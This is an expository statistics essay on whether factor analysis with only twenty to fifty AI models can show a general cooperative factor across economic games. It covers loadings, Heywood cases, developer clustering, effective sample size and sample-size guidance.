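# Factor analysis with few units: what twenty to fifty AI models can show about a general cooperative factor

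## What factor analysis computes when AI models are the units

Factor analysis is a statistical method that accounts for the correlations among many observed scores with a small number of unobserved variables, called factors. Charles Spearman developed it in 1904 for one factor, and Louis Thurstone and others later extended it to several. The Personality Project's textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* describes it as probably the most used procedure in psychological measurement and at times the most disputed. The data usually come from people. Several hundred of them take a battery of tests, and those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The analyst then asks whether a single ability would be enough to produce that pattern.

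Researchers have since run the same calculation on AI models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews two studies of benchmark scores, one by Burnell and colleagues with 29 language models and one by Ilić and Gignac with 591. In both, models that scored well on one benchmark tended to score well on the rest, with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 respectively. These studies concern ability, but one can also ask whether a model that cooperates in one game also cooperates in others, to the point where a single trait, a general cooperative factor, would explain its behaviour in all of them. However, there are only dozens of frontier models, and the method was developed on samples many times that size.

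### The table and the games

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each of the N AI models, which are the units, and a column for each of the p games, which are the indicators. Each cell records how one model behaved in one game, for instance the share of rounds in which it cooperated. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, collected the data for such a table, with 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

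Five games matter most here. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Affonso's version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, which grows by a fixed multiple and is then split equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. In the trust game, one player sends any part of a sum to a second player, the amount sent typically doubles or triples, and the second player returns as much or as little as they like. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. The ultimatum game also lets the second player refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything.

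The five games may not all test the same disposition, though they appear to. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, argue that each game allows particular motives to affect the player's choice. In the dictator game, the other player cannot respond, so a gift can only express unconditional concern for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the choice also depends on what the player expects the other to do. In the ultimatum game, a decent offer may come from fairness or from caution, since low offers risk refusal. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, student players offer about 40%, and offers below 30% are usually refused. Whether one factor underlies all five games is therefore an empirical question.

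Before computing correlations, the analyst standardizes each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts measures such as a cooperation rate and a number of tokens sent on the same scale. Standardizing also removes the average level, leaving only the differences between models. The results would be the same if every model cooperated ten percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma. A game that all models play alike adds little information, since much of the variation left in its column may be noise. The models differ less in Affonso's coordination games than in the cooperation games, with coordination rates for all 25 models between 0.62 and 0.85.

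The analyst uses the standardized table to compute the correlation between each pair of games. Five games give 10 correlations and all 38 give 703, all computed from the same 25 rows.

### One factor and the correlations it implies

The hypothesis of a single factor is one equation for each game:

score = loading × factor + unique part

or, for game 1, z₁ = λ₁F + u₁. Here z₁ is a model's standardized score in the game. F is the model's standing on the factor, also standardized, and it is the same number whichever game the model plays. The loading λ₁ belongs to the game and is the same for all models. The unique part u₁ takes in everything else: a model's peculiar way of reading that game's rules, say, or the luck of a small number of rounds. The hypothesis adds that the unique parts have no correlation with the factor or with one another. That addition is what gives the equation its content,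 since without it any table of scores would satisfy it.

To see what the equation implies for two games, multiply their equations together and average over models:

average of z₁z₂ = λ₁λ₂ × (average of F²) + λ₁ × (average of Fu₂) + λ₂ × (average of Fu₁) + (average of u₁u₂)

For standardized scores the left side is the correlation between the games. On the right, the average of F² is 1, and by hypothesis the last three terms are zero. What remains is

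correlation between games 1 and 2 = λ₁ × λ₂

The same step for a game with itself gives 1 = λ₁² + (variance of u₁). The squared loading is the game's communality, the share of its variance that the factor explains. With several uncorrelated factors, the communality is the sum of the squared loadings. A game with a loading of 0.8 has a communality of 0.64, so the unique part accounts for the other 36% of the variance between models in that game.

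In a correlation matrix built this way, each correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings. The Personality Project chapter gives an example with six indicators whose loadings fall from 0.9 to 0.4. The two strongest correlate at 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) and the two weakest at 0.20 (0.5 × 0.4). Factor analysis starts from the correlations and estimates the loadings that would have produced them.

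A general cooperative factor would be a single F on which scores from many different cooperation games all load positively. If such a factor exists, every pair of cooperation games should correlate positively, and each correlation should equal the product of the two games' loadings. A new cooperation game should also correlate with the existing ones. A model one standard deviation above the average on the factor should score, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the average in a game with a loading of 0.8. Among models at the same level of the factor, cooperation in one game should not predict cooperation in another.

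A cooperative factor should also be distinct from other traits. Kearns takes from psychology the requirement of discriminant validity, under which measures of one trait must correlate more with each other than with measures of something else. If cooperation scores correlated as strongly with auction bids and guessing games as with each other, the common factor would reflect game playing in general, or capability, and calling it "cooperative" would be unjustified. The summary figures in Affonso give mixed evidence on this. Trust rises with cooperation across models, but models that cooperate at high rates do not demand less in bargaining.

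### Exploratory, confirmatory and principal component analysis

An exploratory factor analysis lets every indicator load on every factor and estimates all the loadings from the data. A confirmatory analysis fixes some loadings at zero in advance, based on a hypothesis about which indicators belong to which factor, and then tests whether that hypothesis fits the data. Of the two benchmark studies, the one by Burnell and colleagues was exploratory and found three factors, which they named language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac took the confirmatory approach, starting with categories of human ability. Those categories did not fit, and they settled on a model in which one factor loads on every benchmark, at 0.81 on average.

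With a single factor, exploratory and confirmatory analysis differ less. There are no loadings to fix at zero, so both give the same numbers when they use the same estimation method. They differ only in whether the analyst committed to the hypothesis before looking at the data. Testing the hypothesis also takes enough games. Three games give three correlations for three unknown loadings, which generally leaves nothing to check. At least four games are needed for the correlations to contradict the hypothesis, because four games give six correlations for four loadings.

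Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis and is often used in its place, but a component is a weighted sum of the scores, whereas a factor is a presumed cause of them. The first component uses the weights (with squares that add up to 1) that make the sum vary as much as possible from model to model, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance that another such sum can have while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each standardized indicator has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of p indicators add up to p, and a component with an eigenvalue of 1 has no more variance than a single indicator. In the six-indicator example, the eigenvalues are 3.16, 0.82, 0.72, 0.59, 0.44 and 0.26. The first component accounts for 53% of the total variance, although the underlying factor explains only 45%.

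The surplus comes from the diagonal of the matrix, where each indicator correlates with itself at 1. Component analysis tries to reproduce those ones as well, and in doing so it absorbs some of the unique variance. Factor analysis puts the communalities in their place and fits only what the indicators share. de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*, give the size of the effect for the simplest case, in which all loadings are equal, each indicator belongs to one factor and there is no sampling error:

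component loading = √(λ² + (1 − λ²) / (p/f))

where p/f is the number of indicators per factor. For five games that each load 0.3 on one factor, the formula gives component loadings of 0.52. A weak common thread looks like a respectable one. With 38 games the same loadings would come out at 0.34, and the choice of method would hardly matter.

This partly explains why experienced analysts have disagreed about it. Arthur Jensen, who studied general intelligence, reported that he often ran both analyses on the same data and never found a difference worth mentioning. Critics cited by de Winter and Dodou reply that the simulations favouring components used large, clean sets of indicators, with as many as 36. A study with a handful of cooperation games lacks such a set. Factors are also preferable when the claim is about a general trait, because adding a game that depends on the same factor leaves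 the true loadings of the existing games unchanged, whereas their component loadings change with every addition. Component analysis is more convenient in that the data determine each model's component score exactly, while its factor score remains an estimate. It also cannot return the kind of impossible result that the example below produces.

Analysts usually compare two sets of loadings, such as those from two groups of models, with the congruence coefficient. They multiply each game's two loadings, add up the products, and divide by the square root of (sum of squared loadings in the first set × sum of squared loadings in the second). The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0.95 is a common threshold for treating two factors as equal. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, warn that the coefficient overstates agreement when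 the loadings mostly have the same sign, as they all do on a general factor. For example, if three games have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one group of models and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the other, the order of the games is reversed, but the congruence is still 1.45 / 1.49, or 0.97.

### Three games and 25 models

The problem with few units appears in the smallest possible case. Suppose a general cooperative factor exists, and the prisoner's dilemma loads 0.8 on it, the public goods game 0.7 and the trust game 0.6. With an unlimited number of models, the correlation between any two games would be the product of their loadings. That gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the public goods game and the trust game.

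An analyst who sees only the correlations can recover the loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the prisoner's dilemma and dividing by the third gives (λ₁λ₂ × λ₁λ₃) / λ₂λ₃, which simplifies to λ₁². Here, the communality of the prisoner's dilemma is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and its square root is the loading of 0.8.

In practice, correlations are estimated from a sample, and a sample of 25 models gives imprecise estimates. The usual formula for the standard error of a correlation r, (1 − r²) / √(N − 1), puts the error of the 0.42 at about 0.17. Gnambs (2023), in *A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation*, compared ten such formulas by simulation and recommends a version with N − 3 in place of N − 1, which was the least biased below 40 units and gives 0.18 here. About one sample in six would therefore give a correlation of 0.25 or lower. If that correlation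 came out at 0.25 and the other two stayed the same, the communality of the prisoner's dilemma would be 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.25, or 1.08. The factor would have to explain 108% of the variance between models in that game, leaving the unique part with a variance of −0.08, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

An estimate like this is called a Heywood case, although SAS's documentation page *Heywood Cases and Other Anomalies about Communality Estimates* reserves that name for a communality of exactly 1 and calls anything higher "ultra-Heywood". Possible causes include too little data, the wrong number of factors, and a factor equation that does not suit the data. In the simulations in Cooperman and Waller's *Heywood you go away!* (2022), impossible estimates were associated with small samples, poorly defined factors, and the extraction of too many factors. An analyst with 25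 AI models who gets such an estimate cannot tell from the number alone which of these caused it.

Readers will notice the impossible estimate but not an error of the same size in the other direction, as the middle and last rows of this table show. The rows differ only in the sample correlation between the public goods game and the trust game.

| Public goods–trust correlation | Communality, prisoner's dilemma | Communality, public goods | Communality, trust |
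|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (one standard error low) | 1.08 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.42 (true value) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 0.59 (one standard error high) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the public goods game has become the best indicator of cooperativeness and the prisoner's dilemma the worst, yet every number is admissible and nothing in the output indicates a problem. The table shows how much sampling error in one correlation can change all three loadings. It does not predict how often each result would occur, because in practice all three correlations contain error, and those errors are partly correlated.

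MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, trace the error to the terms that dropped out of the derivation above, which are zero in the population but only near zero in a sample. Among 25 models, a few that happen to read the public goods rules generously will also happen to be trusting for some unrelated reason, so the unique parts of the two games will correlate by chance. With the loadings assumed here, this alone typically shifts the correlation between the games by a little over 0.1 in either direction. Factor analysis can't distinguish that shift from the effect of a real common cause, so it goes into the loadings. With 400 independent models, the standard error of the 0.42 correlation would be about 0.04, and a sample value of 0.25 would be about four standard errors too low, but nobody has 400 independent frontier models. How many are enough depends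 a good deal on the games, and 25 models that share developers may carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

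## What the models are a sample of, and how many count as independent

Suppose an analyst has tested all 25 frontier models that exist, and contributions in the public goods game correlate at 0.42 with trust. These models are not a sample in the usual sense. In *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations*, Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) call such a dataset an apparent population, meaning one that contains every unit, so that nobody could collect more even in principle. If the question is how the two games relate among these 25 models, the answer is 0.42, and the standard error of 0.17 that goes with a sample of 25 does not apply because there is no sampling error to estimate.

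Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) make the same point about the 50 US states in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*. A researcher with data on all 50 knows exactly how the average outcome differs between two groups of states, so the standard error should be zero, yet researchers typically report a positive one. If the data are a random sample of a finite population, the usual sampling variance is multiplied by 1 minus the share sampled. For a random 25 out of 40 existing models, that factor is 0.375, which cuts the standard error of a mean to 61% of its usual size.

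Even when the table is complete, each cell only estimates how the model tends to play, because it comes from a limited number of rounds. Running more rounds reduces the error in these estimates, but adding more models does not.

Under the finite reading, the analyst can make no claim beyond the table. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, give the example of women living in a shelter for abuse victims. A count of how many want a restraining order is enough to plan for the current residents, but it supports no inference about future residents or other shelters. Similarly, the table may be all a company needs to choose among today's models, but a forecast about next year's models requires an inference beyond it.

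The one-factor hypothesis also fits the finite reading badly. It requires the unique parts of the games to have correlations of exactly zero, which almost never happens in a fixed set of 25 models. The hypothesis will therefore almost always be false of the set, whatever process produced the models. It could still be correct to summarize the set by saying that one component accounts for 60% of the variance among these 25, but the claim that a single trait produces the correlations is about a process that could have produced other models.

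### Populations that nobody has drawn from

Most researchers therefore treat their units as draws from a larger, hypothetical population, usually without saying so. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares the scores that models from seven providers gave to the same texts, explicitly treats the seven as draws from a broader population of possible models.

Berk and Freedman object that such a population is defined circularly, as whatever the data would be a random sample of. In their words, "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They would accept the approach only from someone who could describe the process that produced the data and explain why it works like random sampling. Naming a real population, such as all models released in 2026, does not solve this problem if the analyst only imagines the random draw. In practice, models with cheap and stable access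 are more likely to be studied than others.

The hypothetical population is a little more real for AI models than for the 50 states, because developers will release more models, and an analyst can check predictions about them within months. But the process that produces models also changes, so past models may be a poor guide to future ones. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

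Abadie and colleagues describe a different source of uncertainty, which they call design-based. If a state raises its minimum wage, we can't observe what its average earnings would have been without the raise, even with data on all 50 states. Similarly, we can't observe how Gemini 3 Pro would have played if Google had trained it differently. This approach suits claims about training methods, but it needs an account of how units came to receive their treatments. In the simplest case assignment is random, whereas developers choose their methods deliberately and often apply them to a whole product line. A loading is also not the effect of any intervention, so the design-based approach gives it no standard error unless the analyst ties the factor to something a developer could change.

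Abadie and colleagues advise researchers to define the object of interest before choosing the mode of inference. If a general cooperative factor is understood as a trait that future models will also have, inference about it has to treat the models as a sample from a hypothetical population, despite the weaknesses of that approach. A set of 25 models also does not amount to 25 independent draws from that population.

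### Relatives and neighbours

Models from one developer share training data, base models and training methods, so they are not fully independent. Researchers who study human societies have long faced a similar difficulty, called Galton's problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that two languages may share a feature because they inherited it from a common ancestor or picked it up through contact. If ten related languages share two features, they may have inherited both from one ancestor, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

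Evolutionary biologists use a worst case to show the danger of treating related species as independent. Forty species descend from two ancestors, twenty from each, and the species within each group have hardly diverged. Plotted on two traits, they form two clouds of twenty points. A line can be drawn through any two clouds, so the traits look strongly correlated across forty species, although the only evidence is one difference between two ancestors. The comparative method avoids this by using the family tree to find differences between close relatives, which arose separately, and correlating those differences instead of the species' original trait values.

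A family tree of models can be partly recovered from their outputs. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses an algorithm that treats generated tokens as geneticists treat variants of a gene, and it reproduces known families and sub-families. But a tree shows only descent, so it can't represent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model, possibly a competitor's.

### Effective sample size

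The intraclass correlation ρ measures how strongly the models cluster by developer in one game:

ρ = variance between developers / (variance between developers + variance between models of one developer)

*IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, applies the same ratio to repeated attempts at a task. For models grouped by developer, a ρ of 0 means that knowing the developer does not help predict a model's score, and a ρ of 1 means that all models from one developer score alike. ρ is also the expected correlation between two models from the same developer.

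Take m models from one developer, each score with variance σ². The variance of their sum is mσ² plus a contribution of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Independent models would contribute only the first term, so clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by

design effect for a mean = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent models that would estimate the mean equally well.

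Factor analysis uses correlations, though, and they need another formula. Clifford, Richardson and Hemon (1989), in *Assessing the Significance of the Correlation between Two Spatial Processes*, introduced an effective sample size for correlations between two maps, where neighbouring places resemble each other. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, restate it for time series. When two variables are unrelated, the variance of their sample correlation is roughly an average over all N² ordered pairs of units, each unit paired with itself included. Each pair contributes its correlation on the first variable times its correlation on the second. With clusters of m models, a model paired with itself contributes 1, a model paired with each of its m − 1 siblings contributes ρxρy, and all other pairs contribute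 nothing. The variance is then (1 + (m − 1)ρxρy) / N, and so

design effect for a correlation ≈ 1 + (m − 1)ρxρy

*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) gives the same expression for the slope of a regression line, with the within-cluster correlation of the errors in place of ρy. When ρx is 1, this reduces to the design effect for a mean.

The two intraclass correlations are multiplied because clustering makes chance correlations larger only when both sets of scores cluster. If developers differ in the public goods game but not at all in the trust game, clustering does not make the correlation between the two games less precise.

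For 25 models, five from each of five developers, with ρ = 0.5 in both games, the design effect for a mean is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, which leaves 8.3 effective units. For the correlation it is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, which leaves 12.5. Cliff and colleagues define the effective size slightly differently, as 1 plus the inverse of the variance of the estimated correlation. That gives 13.5, or 12.8 after allowing for the two means being estimated from the same 25 models. The effective size for the correlation is therefore roughly 12 or 13. With 25 independent models, a correlation has to exceed 0.40 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. With 12.8 effective models, the threshold is about 0.56.

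| ρ in both games | Effective units for a mean | Effective units for a correlation | Ceiling for a mean | Ceiling for a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.9 | 21.6 | 25 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

The ceilings are the limits that the effective number of independent models approaches as the five developers release more models. They equal the number of developers divided by ρ for a mean, and by ρxρy for a correlation. If ρ is 0.5 for both variables, even a thousand models from these developers would give no more information about a correlation than 20 independent models.

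Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. Cameron and Miller's correction replaces m − 1 with the variance of the family sizes divided by their mean, plus the mean, minus 1. If the five developers contribute 9, 7, 5, 2 and 2 models, the effective sample size for a correlation falls from 12.5 to 10.5.

With ρ = 0.5 in both games, the correlation across all models is half the correlation between developer averages plus half the correlation between models within developers. The first of these is calculated from only five points. Even if developer averages in the two games were unrelated, five points would typically give a correlation of about 0.5 in one direction or the other, which would move the total by 0.25. The two parts may also reflect different things. If developers that train for cooperation in one game train for it in all of them, but scores in different games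 are uncorrelated among models from the same developer, the factor describes company policies more than it describes models.

Economists often handle clusters with standard errors that allow for any pattern of dependence within them. This method needs many clusters, and Cameron and Miller report that "few" can mean anything below 20 to 50. Five or seven developers are too few, and they also allow only a rough estimate of ρ. Even if a test detects no dependence, there may still be enough to make the standard errors misleading. Berk and Freedman simulated probation officers who judge each case partly by one of the four before it. Successive cases correlated at only about 0.12, which is hard to detect, but the true standard error was about 60% larger than the textbook one.

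### Trends over release dates

Models also resemble each other when they come from the same period. If scores in two games each correlate 0.7 with release date and have nothing else in common, the two games will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A third such game will correlate at 0.49 with both. These correlations fit the one-factor equation perfectly, with loadings of 0.7, and a researcher could not tell from them alone that the factor is release date.

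Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that mixing models from different periods inflates the correlations between benchmark scores, because early models do badly across benchmarks and later ones do well. In a set of 19 models, scores on the first component rose with release date, from Llama 2 70B Chat in July 2023 to o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 at the top. Krakauer adds that overlapping training text could also produce positive correlations without any common mechanism.

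The standard adjustment removes the part of each game's scores that date predicts. If two games correlate at 0.60 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with date, the remaining correlation is (0.60 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.22.

A single trend line would probably not be enough for cooperation, because it fell across OpenAI's successive models and rose across Google's. The two trends may cancel when all developers are pooled, so that date appears not to matter. But if trust also fell at OpenAI and rose at Google, the trends within each company would still make scores in the games correlate. Fitting a separate line for each of five developers means estimating five levels and five slopes, ten quantities from 25 models. The adjustment can also remove too much. If developers trained successive models to be more cooperative in every game, the trend would reflect the general factor itself,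 and subtracting it would remove the evidence for that factor.

### How much models from one developer resemble each other

Recent work on model similarity suggests which groupings matter, though it doesn't provide a value of ρ for cooperation. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave the same 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families and measured the distances between their responses. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same family, compared with about five expected by chance. When they compared only the internal geometry of each model's responses, the count fell to 14. Distances between families also shrank with later release dates, so the family boundary matters less among newer models.

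Other measures find smaller family effects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the wording of models' explanations on statistics examinations and found an average similarity of 0.509 within developers and 0.481 between them. OpenAI's models were no more similar to each other than to Anthropic's. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the optional steps that agents take when using software tools and found that pairs from the same family were 5.9 percentage points more alike than other pairs. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 in thinking mode matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these steps more closely than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did (82.6% against 81.0%). That is consistent with distillation between companies, though similarity alone can't establish it. An analyst who clusters only by developer would treat Kimi-K2 and Claude as unrelated.

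Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two of 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. A shared developer added only 2.2 percentage points there and 6.6 on a larger leaderboard, while more accurate models agreed more regardless of developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found similar errors in models from different companies. Across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

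These high figures are correlations across questions, and much of what they capture is common to all models. Standardizing removes that common part, so the figures can't be used as ρ in the design effect. The intraclass correlation ρ depends only on how much more alike related models are than unrelated ones. The likeness shared by every model still matters, because it suggests that all current models come from a narrow range of the possible models.

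The best evidence on cooperation itself is Affonso's finding that a model's developer explains more of the variance in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. The four larger Anthropic models lie between 69.0% and 71.5%, but Anthropic's two small Haiku models are near 40%, and OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%. A ρ of 0.5 therefore illustrates strong but incomplete clustering, and it would be better to report results for a range of values.

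### What extra versions, personas and runs add

Researchers with few models can lengthen the table by adding variants of those already in it. What each new row adds depends on what differs between it and the existing rows.

Older and smaller versions add differences between models, as the fall from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano shows. Different settings of one model add much less. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), the topics produced by the instruct and thinking variants of Qwen3-235B had a similarity of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those from two sizes of GPT-OSS reached 0.94. DeepSeek's models were an exception. Yang and colleagues list 18 models, but ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 appears three times, and counting different reasoning settings as one leaves 14 named models from eight developers.

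Adding a model from a new developer raises the effective sample size more than adding another model from a developer already in the sample. In the example of 25 models from five developers with ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size for a correlation rises by 0.75 with a model from a new developer and by 0.14 with another model from one of the five.

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. They sample the change within one training run, and neighbouring ones will be nearly identical. Fine-tunes, made by training a finished model further, sample the effect of that extra training on a common base. Kim and colleagues found that a shared base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 points, slightly more than a shared company did. Having many fine-tunes doesn't solve this problem, because even a weak correlation within large clusters can make the default standard errors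 far too small. Cameron and Miller cite a wage study of 18,946 workers in 49 states, where an intraclass correlation of only 0.032 made the correct standard errors 3.7 times the default ones. However, a researcher can assign the extra training at random. The design-based reading then rests on a real assignment, and the experiment can show whether training for cooperation in one game carries over to others in that base model.

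Personas are characters that a prompt asks the model to play. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (Milička, 2024) separates the model from the entities it simulates. On this view, saying that a model can do something means that someone has found an entity based on it that can. A hundred personas on one model sample the variance between prompts. If some prompts describe generous people and others selfish ones, scores will probably rise and fall together across games and produce a strong factor. That factor comes from the prompts, and models in their default state need not differ in the same way. The default assistant is also a simulated entity, so the analyst has to keep the prompt the same for every row.

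Repeated runs sample only the chance variation within a model, which may be small. In *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning, eight models each ran 20 times in two configurations, and the intraclass correlation was 0.949, so about 5% of the variance lay between runs. With that reliability, using a single run per game would lower a true correlation of 0.42 to 0.40. Averaging a thousand runs would bring it back to 0.42, but its standard error across 25 independent models would still be 0.17. Cooperation in a short game may well be noisier than reasoning accuracy, in which case averaging over runs would raise the observed correlation more.

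Entering the runs as separate rows is a mistake. For 25 models with 1,000 runs each, standard software would use an N of 25,000 and report a standard error of about 0.005. With an intraclass correlation of 0.949 for runs within models, the design effect for a correlation leaves about 28 effective units, even if the models are independent. A table of 1,000 runs from a single model contains no differences between models. The seventh run of the prisoner's dilemma is unrelated to the seventh run of the trust game, so the two columns should correlate at zero apart from chance, even if a general cooperative factor separates that model from every other.

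## How many models are needed, given the games

Textbooks used to give fixed numbers for sample size. In the list that MacCallum and colleagues compiled, Gorsuch recommends at least 100 units, Guilford 200 and Cattell 250, while Comrey and Lee rate 100 units as poor, 300 as good and 1,000 as excellent. Other rules set the number of units per indicator, from 3 to 20. At ten per indicator, a study with 38 games would need 380 models. Dropping 33 of the games would cut the requirement to 50 models, even though the analyst would then know less about the factor.

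Little evidence supported these numbers. Osborne and Costello (2004), in *Sample size and subject to item ratio in principal components analysis*, note that the widely cited ten-to-one rule had no published research behind it. Most researchers did not follow it either. *Best Practices in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Costello and Osborne, 2005) surveyed two years of psychology articles. About 63% of the 303 analyses in them had ten or fewer people per item, and 15% had two or fewer.

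Some small samples had also been enough. Barrett and Kline took a personality questionnaire with 16 scales and 491 respondents, and recovered the factors of the full sample from 48 people. For a second questionnaire, with 90 items, they needed 112 people, or 1.2 per item. MacCallum and colleagues concluded that the rules were based on a misconception that the minimum is the same for every study, and that it depends mainly on the communalities.

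### Why high communalities protect a small sample

In their argument, the damage from chance correlations of the unique parts depends on how much weight those correlations receive. Write each game's unique part as θ × e, where e is standardized and θ = √(1 − λ²) is the game's unique loading. In a sample, the link between two games is then

λ₁λ₂ × (variance of F) + λ₁θ₂ × r(F, e₂) + λ₂θ₁ × r(F, e₁) + θ₁θ₂ × r(e₁, e₂)

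where each r is a correlation that has arisen by chance. With 25 independent models, such a correlation is typically about 0.20 in one direction or the other, since its standard error is 1/√(N − 1). Adding models makes the r's smaller. Better indicators leave the r's as they are but shrink the θ's that multiply them. If both games load 0.9, the last term multiplies a chance correlation of 0.20 by 0.19, and almost nothing of it reaches the data. If both load 0.4, it multiplies the same 0.20 by 0.84.

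The table gives the result for 25 independent models and two games with equal loadings. The last column is the usual standard error of a correlation, which covers all the terms together.

| Loading of both games | True correlation | Typical shift from the unique parts alone | Standard error of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
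| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The error is about 9% of the correlation when loadings are 0.9, but larger than the correlation when they are 0.4. With loadings of 0.4, reducing the error to 9% of the correlation would take about 4,900 models.

The same expression shows why extra factors make estimates worse. Each one adds its own chance correlations with every unique part and another set of loadings to estimate. The effect of extra games is harder to predict, because they bring more chance correlations but also more data per loading. With one factor, p games supply (p − 1)/2 correlations for each loading, which is 2 for five games and 18.5 for 38. MacCallum and colleagues could not derive which effect would be larger, so they used simulation.

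They used nine artificial populations with known loadings. Three had 20 indicators and three factors, three had 20 indicators and seven factors, and three had 10 indicators and three factors. In each group of three, one population had high communalities (0.6 to 0.8), one had wide communalities (0.2 to 0.8) and one had low communalities (0.2 to 0.4). They drew 100 samples of each size (60, 100, 200 and 400 units) from every population, extracted the correct number of factors, and computed the congruence between the sample loadings and the true ones. They counted congruence of 0.92 or more as good, 0.82 to 0.92 as borderline and below 0.68 as terrible.

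Communality accounted for 41% of the variance in congruence, sample size for 15%, and the mix of indicators and factors for 11%. When communalities were high, sample size hardly mattered. When communalities were high or varied widely, 60 units were enough for good recovery of three factors, and 100 were enough for seven. When communalities were low, three factors required no more than 200 units, but even 400 were not enough for seven.

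Small samples also produced many failed computations. With 60 units, seven factors and low communalities, only 4.1% of the analyses converged on a solution without a Heywood case. With three factors on the same number of indicators, 87% did. But the failures made little difference to the average recovery. MacCallum and colleagues ran the whole study both with and without the failed solutions, and the average congruence in any condition changed by no more than 0.02. A Heywood case in one game is therefore a warning, but the loadings of the other games may still be usable.

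The sample size they recommend depends on the communalities. If all are above about 0.6, well under 100 units can be enough. If they are around 0.5, the recommendation is 100 to 200. If most are lower, a study with six or seven indicators per factor probably needs well over 100 units, and one with three or four needs at least 300. A study with many weak factors and low communalities needs well over 500.

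Osborne and Costello made the best case for keeping the ratio. They reanalysed an earlier simulation of principal components with 36 to 144 indicators and 50 to 1,000 units, and found that the ratio of units to indicators predicted three of five measures of accuracy even after controlling for the number of units. But a higher ratio can come from more units or from fewer indicators, and in the same data results were generally better with more indicators. So their finding gives no reason to drop games. The size of the loadings was again the best predictor in most comparisons.

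### Results for fewer than fifty units

Sixty units is still more than most studies of frontier models will have. Geneticists who work with inbred animals have even fewer, often under 30 strains and sometimes under 10. Preacher and MacCallum (2002) simulated this case in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research*. It closely resembles the case of AI models, because a strain's score is an average over many animals, just as a model's score can be an average over many rounds. Such averages contain little noise, so Preacher and MacCallum set communalities at 0.8 to 0.9.

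The study varied the number of units (10, 20, 30 or 50), factors (two or four) and indicators (10, 25 or 40), and analysed 7,200 samples. Recovery was good in most conditions but dropped sharply below about 20 units. The number of units explained 51% of the variance in congruence and the number of factors 29%. The number of indicators explained almost none, so with such high communalities, more games would not have fixed poor recovery.

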